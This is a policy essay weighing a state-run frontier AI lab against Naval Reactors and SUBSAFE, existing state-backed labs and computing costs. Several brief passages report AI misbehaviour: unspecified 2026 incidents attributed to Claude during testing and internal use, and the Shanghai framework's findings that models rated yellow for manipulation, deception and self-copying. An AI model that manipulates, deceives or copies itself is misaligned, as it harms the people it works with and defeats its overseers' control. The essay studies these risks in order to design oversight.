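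The claim about radioactivity likewise rules out only harmful releases. The *Fact Sheet on U.S. Nuclear Powered Warship (NPW) Safety* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs contains a similar assurance that the US government gave Japan. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that the submarine Houston had leaked slightly radioactive water for up to two years, including on visits to Japan. The leak did not contradict the claim, because the amounts were too small to hurt anyone.

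The programme has also held itself to a stricter radiation standard than the law required. It limited each worker's dose to 5 rem a year long before that became the federal limit in 1994, and it reports that nobody has exceeded it since 1968.

### Thresher and SUBSAFE

A submarine can sink even if its reactor is safe. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause remains unknown. The Navy's best explanation, given in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), is that a pipe joint failed, seawater short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. The crew then tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

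Shipyard workers had already tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found 14% below standard. At that rate, more than 400 joints could have been defective.

Within two months the Navy set up a certification programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or help it recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

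SUBSAFE requires signed records of the materials, welds, inspections and tests, which the Navy calls objective quality evidence and keeps for the life of the submarine. Sullivan testified that without these records the Navy cannot certify a submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

The programme also divides authority among three offices. Programme managers handle cost and schedule. A technical authority is responsible for the safety requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. A safety and quality office audits the work. Each can halt certification until its concern is resolved.

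Sullivan counted 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Only one has sunk at sea since, the Scorpion, in 1968 with 99 men aboard. It was not certified under the SUBSAFE programme, and Sullivan thought SUBSAFE would not have prevented its loss.

The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because losses had already become rarer. Only three of the 16 submarines sank after the Second World War. Still, certified submarines have gone more than sixty years without a sinking, which is hard to attribute to luck. The programme's narrow scope also leaves some risks uncovered. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to the submarine Miami in dry dock, and the Navy scrapped it.

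SUBSAFE itself has needed correction. In the mid-1980s reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy created the independent safety and quality office in 1985, more than twenty years after SUBSAFE began. The Navy's checks also failed for three decades to expose a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, who faked test results for submarine hull steel from 1985 to 2017.

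### The comparison with NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had punched a hole in its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam in its *Report Volume I* (2003). It compared the shuttle programme with Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, among others.

| Practice | The Navy programmes | The shuttle programme |
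|---|---|---|
| Exceptions to safety rules | Rare; under SUBSAFE, programme managers need the technical authority's approval | More common; the programme manager could approve them |
| Money and deadlines | SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure | The programme manager had to balance safety against cost and schedule |
| Disagreement | Managers had to look for it | Dissent struggled to reach the top |
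| Past accidents | Regular training on them | Little formal training on them |

Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and NASA managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. During Columbia's last flight, they rejected engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. Naval Reactors, by contrast, had taught more than 5,000 people about NASA's 1986 Challenger accident.

After Challenger, a presidential commission had already told NASA to create an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and local safety staff still got most of their funding from the programmes they checked. Both the Navy and NASA were public bodies doing dangerous, prestigious work, so public ownership can't explain why the Navy did so much better.

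The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed the Navy's safety record mainly to its separation of technical authority from the managers responsible for money and deadlines. That explanation fits SUBSAFE well, but NASA's study found that Naval Reactors was organised more like the shuttle programme, because its director was in charge of both the engineers and the project officers. Its safety section had no special veto. The independence of technical staff therefore explains only part of the reactor record. The expertise of its leaders, the habit of written dissent and the forgiving design of the reactors probably matter as well.

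The comparison also has limits as evidence. The board chose organisations it already considered successful, so it could not tell which of their practices made them successful. Two Navy officials helped write and verify NASA's description of their programmes.

### Why the Navy's task was easier

The Navy's reactors are small and stable. Their designers leave wide safety margins, so operators usually have time to correct a fault, whereas a space shuttle could fail in seconds. By 2003 the Navy had installed 27 reactor designs in 210 ships, while the shuttle had spent only about three years in orbit. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* reports two fatal accidents in 113 shuttle flights.

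AI is closer to the shuttle in this respect, and its failures are harder to predict than a reactor's. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as producing too much power or losing its cooling, and can calculate what would follow. Nobody can yet calculate when a model will start pursuing aims its developers did not intend. An AI agent can also break into another organisation's systems before anyone reads its transcript.

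The maturity of the technology is a weaker objection, because it was new when Rickover began. He tried two designs at sea, one cooled by pressurised water and the other by liquid metal, then settled on water. His successors have spent decades improving that basic type. But an AI lab that stayed at the frontier would have to keep changing its models and training methods, so it would have much less time to learn from each one.

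Naval Reactors also had an unusually stable mission. The Navy wanted reliable ships, and the programme, like the weapons laboratories, had no commercial rival. Its operators lived beside the reactors, which gave them a strong personal reason to be careful, whereas most people exposed to an AI lab's mistakes would be outsiders.

But the nature of the work can't fully explain the Navy's success, because the Soviet navy did the same work much less safely. Three of its submarine reactor accidents, in 1961, 1968 and 1985, killed more than 20 people. The Soviet programme also belonged to a state, and it was rushing to catch up with the Americans. Some Soviet submarines were faster than any American one, so Naval Reactors did face competition. It could put reliability first because the US Navy was willing to accept slower submarines.

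### Secrecy and Rickover's role

Most of the programme's technical requirements are secret, and outsiders have little formal power over reactor safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisers review new designs but do not license them. Naval Reactors' own staff compile the radiation dose figures it publishes, including those for 2025 in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026). The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, 2003), which has no authority over naval reactors, praised the programme's commitment to safety, relying largely on such reports.

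The best outside evidence dates from the early 1990s, when Congress's auditors spent 14 months examining the programme's laboratories and sites with unrestricted access and found no significant deficiencies. Foreign governments also act as a check, because nuclear-powered ships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies, and a serious accident could close many of those ports to them. The risk of losing these ports gives Naval Reactors a reason to prevent accidents even without a regulator, but a secret AI lab might have no similar incentive.

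Rickover ran the programme for more than 33 years. It has now run for longer without him and still reports no reactor accident, which suggests that its safety record did not depend on his continued presence. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an order preserving the office's powers, and Congress later made them law. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) attributes the record to principles Rickover left behind, including simple designs, written procedures and continuous oversight. The society represents nuclear professionals, so it may be inclined to admire the programme, but the dates support its account.

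It may still take someone like Rickover to start such an organisation, and giving one person so much power has risks. In 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, which built its submarines. The director's eight-year term doesn't guarantee continuity. John Richardson left in 2015, after about three years, to become head of the Navy.

### What a frontier lab could copy

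Rickover warned against picking out one feature as the key to his programme, because each part depended on the others. A director with a long term, for instance, could simply protect bad practices for longer if nobody below was free to object. Even so, several features could work together at a frontier lab:

- A technically qualified director with a long fixed term, who answers for a model from its design until the lab deletes its weights.
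- Inspectors who work at the lab's computing centres, report to a separate headquarters and can stop a training run or test.
- Written objections that managers must send upwards, and a requirement to report small failures.
- A technical authority, with no responsibility for budgets or release dates, that must approve any exception to the safety rules.

SUBSAFE's narrow scope may be the easiest part to copy. A lab could start with a few dangers that engineers know how to check for, such as a test computer with an unintended internet connection or an employee with permission to copy the weights. It could then refuse to run a model without signed evidence that the safeguards work. This rule might have prevented some of Anthropic's 2026 incidents.

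Applying Naval Reactors' methods to an AI lab would not show that a model's aims were safe. NASA found that the Navy wrote requirements it knew it could meet and allowed very few exceptions, while NASA set ambitious goals and expected to waive many of them. A lab that promised to prove its models harmless would soon have to waive that requirement too, because nobody yet knows how to prove it.

A private company could also adopt most of these practices. The government's main advantage is that it can keep paying for careful work that earns no revenue. The Department of Energy (2025) requested $2.346 billion for its part of Naval Reactors in fiscal year 2026. Bowman told Congress that when his engineers needed more time or money to solve a problem safely, he asked for it. A state lab would need a sponsor willing to grant such requests even while a rival was releasing better models.

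## State-backed AI labs that already exist

No government had trained a frontier model by early December 2026. Several have paid for language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, but these are far weaker than the best private ones. The United States has more money and more experience running government laboratories than any of these governments, yet it has mostly chosen to work through companies.

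### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which is supposed to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, mainly by using AI. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the department set itself 26, from cheaper fusion power to digitising old nuclear records. None of the 26 is to build a frontier model.

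Much of the Genesis Mission consists of research grants. In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, the department's own laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*. The total had reached 297 by October, when the department awarded a further $159 million to 12 larger projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's name for AI in general. The money went to work such as simulating a fusion machine and designing enzymes.

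The Genesis Mission's budget is smaller than the announced figure suggests. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counts datasets and research facilities as well as grants from more than 15 agencies. Lockwood, the supercomputing specialist, notes that the mission began without additional funding. By the time the department was choosing its first projects, it had awarded $320 million for a shared computing platform and offered about $294 million to research teams. IFP traced most of this money to the department's ordinary budget.

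Trump then asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, the money would have come out of the department's main science budget, and a House spending bill left the office unfunded. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputes reports that it is taking money from other research (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

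Companies have pledged more than the department has awarded in grants. In October 2026, eleven of them promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Anthropic and Google are also contributing. The pledges may cost the donors much less than $2.4 billion, because a company can value credits at its own list prices. The department would be judging a donor if it had to decide whether one of these companies' models was dangerous.

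### Whose computers, and whose models

The new supercomputers also depend on companies. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee planned to have Lux, a machine with about 10,000 AMD chips, running by July 2026. According to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026), the laboratory supplies the building, power and staff but leases the computer. A second AMD machine, Discovery, is due in 2028.

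Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago is getting two supercomputers, Equinox with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice with 100,000. *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* gave a 2026 delivery date only for Equinox. Lockwood found it unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would be located or what research it was for.

Officials acknowledge that they aren't trying to compete with industry. "The government is not going to design the new biggest machines," Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a conference in May 2026. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, called all federal AI spending "a rounding error" next to industry's, in GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster*.

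One laboratory, Argonne National Laboratory, does train its own general-purpose language model, on a small scale. It took the design of Meta's Llama 3, changed the sizes of the inner layers to suit its Aurora supercomputer, and trained the result on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Argonne's *AuroraGPT* describes plans for a series of models, the largest with 400 billion parameters or more, but the one it reports finishing has 7 billion. Argonne paid for the project from its internal research fund, according to a talk by Thakur (2025), *AuroraGPT*.

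By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data. For AuroraGPT, this gives about 8 × 10²² operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's xAI in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 6,000 times as many. The leading companies no longer publish such figures, but the best models of late 2026 have probably used even more.

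Solstice could close much of that gap. If each of its 100,000 Blackwell chips performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, Solstice would need about two months to match the computation used to train Grok 4. The department would have to reserve the whole machine for one model and find people who knew how to train it, and it has announced no plan to do so.

The department's actual plan is a scientific model called Genesis-Science-1, announced in the summer of 2026. Its scientists will provide data, set tasks and judge the results. A private company, Arcee AI, will obtain the computing power, train the model and release its weights publicly, according to the company's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). This leaves less of the work in government hands than even the contractor-operated weapons laboratories do.

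Genesis-Science-1 has written rules. Its tools will run in isolated environments, the system will log each command and code change, and people will approve decisions that affect safety, security or publication. The model will not get blanket access to the Department of Energy's systems. These rules are sensible, and some address the kind of trouble Claude caused in 2026. But they bind only those who choose to follow them, since anyone can download the weights and use them without these controls. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* leaves each institution to design and enforce its own controls.

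The Department of Energy also intends to test its models itself. Its *Models Team Fact Sheet* lists safety, accuracy and robustness among the things laboratory staff will measure. No outsider can block a release on the basis of the results. The department is using AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of nuclear weapons parts, and it will itself decide how much testing it can safely cut. So far, federal leadership has produced some written rules for one model, but no rules that are enforced.

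### Apertus

Switzerland has built the clearest example of a publicly owned model. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, made Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on a public supercomputer, Alps, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at once. The training data contained 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English. The wider Swiss AI Initiative behind Apertus had 20 million francs in funding and a large allocation of computing time on Alps.

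The Apertus team followed stricter data rules than any leading private lab is known to follow. Website owners can ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Many did so only after ChatGPT appeared, when older copies of their pages were already in public archives. The team applied the requests in force in early 2025 to those older copies too, and removed them from its training data. It also filtered out personal data such as email addresses, and used a training method that ignores a small share of tokens so that the model is less likely to memorise and repeat long passages word for word.

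Outsiders can check much of this because the universities published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts for rebuilding the dataset. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe their training data only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell which sites they used or whether they honoured a particular request.

These rules seem to have reduced the model's ability only slightly. On six common tests of language and reasoning, the untuned 70-billion-parameter Apertus averaged 67.5%, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, which was trained on a similar amount of text under less strict rules. The tests are fairly easy, and Apertus is weaker at mathematics and programming than the best commercial models of its size. Llama 3.1 was also more than a year old when Apertus came out, and Meta had a larger version. The Swiss model is far from the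 frontier mainly because it is small and was trained with little computing power. A richer government could have built a bigger model under the same data rules.

Part of the Swiss standard is enforceable. Switzerland is outside the European Union, but a developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and the European Commission can now penalise those that don't. The universities wrote Apertus's documentation with these EU rules in mind. In Switzerland, the federal data protection commissioner can order the universities to change how they handle personal data. However, the criminal fines in the Swiss data protection act apply to private persons, not federal bodies. Konisky and Teodoro found similar but milder leniency towards government bodies in the United States.

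Apertus's published safety tests are much less thorough than its data rules. They mostly cover toxic language, social bias and harmful requests, while private labs' reports on their best models also cover biological weapons, hacking and deception. Leaving those tests out is defensible for a model as weak as Apertus, but it would not be for a state-owned frontier model. Because anyone can copy Apertus's weights, the universities could not withdraw it if someone later found a serious danger.

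### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020 with city government support, has come closer to the frontier. Its Intern-S1 model, released in July 2025, has 241 billion parameters and specialises in science. The laboratory reported that the model scored 77.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 83.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 87.5% for Grok 4. Leading private models had passed 90% by the end of the year. A successor released in February 2026 has about a trillion parameters but uses only around 22 billion for each token.

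But the laboratory built Intern-S1 from Qwen3, a model that the technology company Alibaba had already trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The laboratory added its own image-reading component and trained the combined model on another 5 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, Alibaba did about 85% of the computing. A state lab can get near the frontier this way with relatively little computing of its own, as long as a private company such as Alibaba keeps publishing its weights.

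The laboratory's written standard is more original. In July 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. The framework sorts models into three zones for each danger. Developers can release green models routinely, must add stronger safeguards and control the release of yellow ones, and must suspend development or deployment of red ones. On paper, this is at least as strict as American companies' frameworks, particularly since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

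The laboratory then used the scheme to test leading Chinese and American models for risks from hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception, automated AI research, self-copying and collusion between AI agents. No model reached a red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and some reasoning models were in it for deception or self-copying. The laboratory could not rule out that most models also belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. No other state-backed lab has published tests of such a wide range of dangers, and few private labs have published results for their competitors' models.

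It is less clear that the framework constrains the laboratory itself. Intern-S1 came out the same month with public weights. According to its report, the model is good at planning how to make chemical compounds, but the report does not assign it to a zone. If Intern-S1 was in the yellow zone for chemical risks, as many models of similar ability may have been, the framework called for controlled release, but publishing the weights made control impossible. The framework offers protocols for developers to adopt, and no outside body is responsible for making the laboratory follow them.

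### Abu Dhabi, Spain and Singapore

The Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute briefly led the field in open models. Its Falcon 40B topped a widely used ranking in mid-2023. Falcon 180B, released that September, was larger than any model Meta had released by then and scored slightly better. The institute trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon.

That lead lasted only months, and the institute turned to models that run on cheap hardware. The largest model in its Falcon-H1 family, released in May 2025, has 34 billion parameters. Abu Dhabi kept its interest in frontier AI through its state-backed investment company MGX, which bought shares in OpenAI and xAI.

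Public ownership did not raise the safety standard at the institute. The institute released a large sample of its training text, which is more than most companies do. But for Falcon 180B, it advised users to add their own guardrails before using the model in a product, and it published nothing like the Shanghai framework. The government also set up a company, AI71, to sell services based on Falcon, so the institute has its own commercial reasons to release models quickly.

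Spain and Singapore have built models mainly to serve languages that American companies neglect. Neither country set out to make frontier AI safer. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained the 40-billion-parameter ALIA from scratch on text in 35 European languages. AI Singapore, a national programme, trained its first small SEA-LION models from scratch, then switched to adapting models from Meta, Google and Alibaba for South-East Asian languages. Its switch suggests that even a rich government can find it hard to justify training a model from scratch when better ones are free.

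The table uses the same rule of thumb, except for Apertus, whose builders published their own estimate.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) | Grok 4 used about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT (Argonne) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 0.08 × 10²⁴ | 6,000 times as much |
| Falcon 180B (Abu Dhabi) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 130 times |
| Intern-S1 (Shanghai) | 241 billion, about 28 billion active | 41 trillion, including Alibaba's 36 trillion | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 90 times |
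| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 75 times |

All four models were trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Above that threshold, the European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and requires its developer to assess and reduce the danger. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The rules for the most powerful private models therefore do not apply to these public ones, and nobody has yet seen how a regulator would treat a state lab whose model exceeded either threshold.

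### Why China steers its labs instead of owning them

China's best-known AI developers are mostly private as well. The hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek, and Alibaba is publicly traded. The Chinese government could take over either company with far less legal trouble than the US government would have taking over OpenAI. It has left them private, probably because it can already make them do most of what it wants.

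Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it generally has to register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A company that fails cannot launch, so private firms in China face an enforced standard before release, which no American lab did in late 2026. However, most of the 31 risks involve political content, discrimination or people's legal rights. The underlying rules also exempt models not offered to the public, so they don't cover testing and internal use, where Claude's worst incidents occurred.

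The government has other means of influence. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and got a seat on its board. City governments have invested in the AI company Zhipu. Local authorities subsidise computing, and officials have reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

China has also tried running AI labs directly. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry support, unveiled Wu Dao 2.0. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, though it used only some of them at a time. Tang Jie, who led the project, had helped found the company Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, started Moonshot in 2023. Both companies later released much stronger models than the academy did.

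Political direction can set back an AI lab, as it did with DeepSeek. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, officials encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei's chips to reduce China's dependence on Nvidia. In August, the Financial Times reported that the training had kept failing, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the finished model. A state-owned lab might have found it much harder to switch back, just as Springfield Armory could not easily abandon the Army's preferred cartridge.

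A seizure could also frighten other founders and investors. Between 2020 and 2022, the government cancelled Ant Group's stock market launch, fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and tightened rules across the industry, and Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value. Officials have since tried to repair relations. Liang was among the business leaders who met President Xi Jinping in February 2025.

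No Chinese official has published an analysis of the benefits and drawbacks of owning a frontier lab, so the government's motives are partly guesswork. China also relies on private firms in industries such as electric cars, and its choice may owe more to that general policy than to anything specific to AI. Still, the government faces few legal obstacles to ownership and already has several state labs, yet it has left the frontier to private companies. This suggests that the main drawback of owning a lab is that it would lose speed and staff, which compensating shareholders would not fix.

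The United States would gain more from buying an AI lab than China, which gains little extra authority over a company it can already command. The US government has few settled powers over what happens inside a private lab, but Congress could grant it many of those powers without a purchase. China's example is less encouraging about how a government would use them. Its enforced rules mostly control what chatbots say, and its most detailed plan for catastrophic risks, the Shanghai framework, remains voluntary.

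## What the computing would cost

A government lab that trained one model a year, some months behind the leaders, would need about $10 billion a year for computing. Keeping up with the leaders would have cost about $50 billion in 2026, and their spending is growing three- or fourfold each year. The United States could raise either sum but would have more trouble spending it quickly enough. A lab that kept up would also face much of the pressure that makes private labs hurry.

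### One training run

A budget can start from Grok 4, released in mid-2025, which took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, still the largest estimate for any known training run. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continues for another year, a model released in mid-2026 would take 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly 400 times what Apertus used. This figure is a guess based on the trend, and individual models depart from that trend.

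*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) shows how to convert operations into dollars by dividing the total by the number of operations a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. Nvidia's H100, researchers' standard unit, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in a large run it spends much of its time waiting for data. At 30% of its maximum, the run would take about 2.3 billion chip-hours, or roughly a million H100s for 100 days.

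Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with 1.9 gigawatts of power. At that ratio, the equivalent of a million H100s would need about 1.1 gigawatts, a fifth of New York City's average electricity use.

Denain and Wu assume a rent of $1.50 to $3 an hour. At $2, the run costs just under $5 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but the largest known run in the Epoch AI database it uses is a fifth the size of this one. Poleg's chart also counts hardware wear and energy rather than a cloud company's price.

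Buying the chips would cost much more at first. The equivalent of a million H100s would cost about $43 billion, including costs other than hardware, or about $11 billion a year over four years. This estimate uses price and performance figures from Berg and Ho (2025), *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, adjusted for a year of improvement. Buying is cheaper than renting if the lab keeps the chips busy for more than about seven months of the year, so a lab that wanted only one training run should rent.

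### Experiments and users

Most research computing is used before the final training run, for work such as small experiments, generating training data and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu found that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. A company also needs chips to answer its users' requests. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and users in 2025.

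In the low case, the lab trains a model with 10²⁷ operations, which would put it about seven months behind the trend. It learns from what the leaders have already tried, so the final training run takes 23% of its research computing, as at MiniMax. It serves three million federal employees and troops at $600 each a year. OpenAI's spending works out at about $25 a user, but the figure here is higher because government staff might use the model for long, expensive tasks.

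The high case copies OpenAI, which planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

| Yearly computing cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $1.9 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Other research | $6.4 billion | $20.3 billion |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | $25 billion |
| Total | About $10 billion | About $50 billion |

The high total fits what Anthropic spends. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's computing and infrastructure bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A state lab with no public users could cut the high total by up to half.

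Even the low total could be a large overestimate. MiniMax spent about $141 million on research computing in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Copying may explain some of this low spending. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. An American government lab could hardly do the same without permission, but it could save money by starting from published weights, as the Shanghai laboratory did.

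### A bill that triples

Anthropic's computing bill has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, a state lab would need to spend $150–200 billion in 2027 to keep up with them. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $448 billion by the end of 2030, mostly on computing. That averages more than $100 billion a year, not counting any new contracts.

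The low case has the same problem. If Congress held the budget at $10 billion, better chips would let the lab train a model about 30% larger the next year, while the leaders' models grew fivefold. The lab would go from seven months behind the leaders to about seventeen.

This growth can't continue for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they kept expanding a third faster than the total supply, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry could build chips. A government that waited until then might find it easier to catch up, but private labs might already have built the models it was most worried about.

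### Compared with other large programmes

The technology companies' spending is far larger than in either case. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* put the largest cloud companies' AI capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $740 billion in total, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. The data centres this money pays for serve many customers besides the frontier labs, so a state lab wouldn't have to match the spending.

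Berg and Ho measure government programmes by their share of national income. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% at its peak, equal to about $122 billion in today's economy. NASA took 0.8% at the height of the Apollo programme, or $244 billion. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) gives about 0.4% for both. The Apollo figures probably differ because Berg and Ho count all of NASA's spending in its peak year.

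| Comparison | Amount | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four technology companies' capital spending, 2026 | $740 billion | 1% | 7% |
| NASA at Apollo's peak, as a share of today's economy | $244 billion | 4% | 20% |
| Federal research and development | $200 billion | 5% | 25% |
| Manhattan Project at its peak, on the same basis | $122 billion | 8% | 41% |
| Department of Energy, whole budget | Roughly $50 billion | 20% | 100% |

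The figure for federal research comes from Schneier and Sanders. The low case would be a large but not extraordinary new programme, costing a little over four times what the Department of Energy requested for Naval Reactors. The high case would double the department's budget in the first year. If costs then tripled, the lab's spending would overtake the Manhattan Project's in the second year.

### How large a run a national project could reach

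Berg and Ho estimated that if the United States spent on that scale and put the private sector's AI chips under one project, it could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times the largest run known when they wrote, in July 2025, and 10,000 times GPT-4's.

This figure comes from two estimates. The first assumes the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware that gets 30% more cost-effective annually. The chips then run for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, using less precise arithmetic that doubles that maximum. This gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second estimate extends the trend in Nvidia's sales, which would give the project the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

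Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts. A power plant larger than 3 gigawatts has taken about five years to build. But companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired plants in 2027, and Berg and Ho thought the government could direct enough of that power to one place. They estimated that the generating equipment would cost only about $8 billion and concluded that the supply of chips would limit the run more than the supply of power.

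More than half of the period considered has passed without a national project, so the spending route is now mostly closed. Taking over existing chips has become more feasible. Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expected the stock to roughly triple in 2026, so the 27 million probably exist already, though other people are using them.

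Berg and Ho assume ample political support and acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. They also warn that developers need time for trial runs between one size of model and the next. That matters for safety because the estimate shows only how large a model the country could physically train, not whether anyone could test or control it. If the fivefold trend holds, the largest private run at the end of 2027 would be about a seventh the size of the project's, so the project would be creating the most dangerous model in the world with nobody else's experience to learn from.

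### What is harder than raising the money

Private labs buy computing years ahead. Anthropic promised Amazon more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Congress usually decides spending a year at a time, and the Antideficiency Act generally forbids officials to promise money that Congress hasn't yet provided. In autumn 2025 Congress missed its funding deadline, much of the government closed for 43 days, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) sent about 1,400 employees home.

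Short contracts are also expensive. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5 billion in one quarter on computing it had booked at short notice. The company told investors that this computing cost "significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts. Congress can make exceptions. The Navy buys submarines under multi-year contracts, and much of the Energy Department's money remains available until it is spent. A state lab would need similar treatment from the start.

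Purchasing rules add delay. Federal agencies normally have to invite competing bids, and a losing bidder can challenge the result at the Government Accountability Office, which has up to 100 days to rule. The work usually has to wait for that ruling. By comparison, xAI built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months.

Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, points out that the Energy Department has avoided some of these problems for decades by working through contractors and computer makers, and that most of the cost of a public AI system would come from duplicating infrastructure that industry has already built. This suggests the government should lease computing, as it is doing for the Genesis Mission. But leasing would leave the lab dependent on companies that supply its competitors or compete with it themselves.

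Even companies with plenty of money can't always get chips. Chip rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, both owned by a direct competitor. Chips also become outdated quickly. Performance for the price improves by about 30% a year, so after four years the same money buys almost three times as much computing. A lab with a million chips would have to spend about $11 billion a year to replace them, whereas a plutonium building can last for decades.

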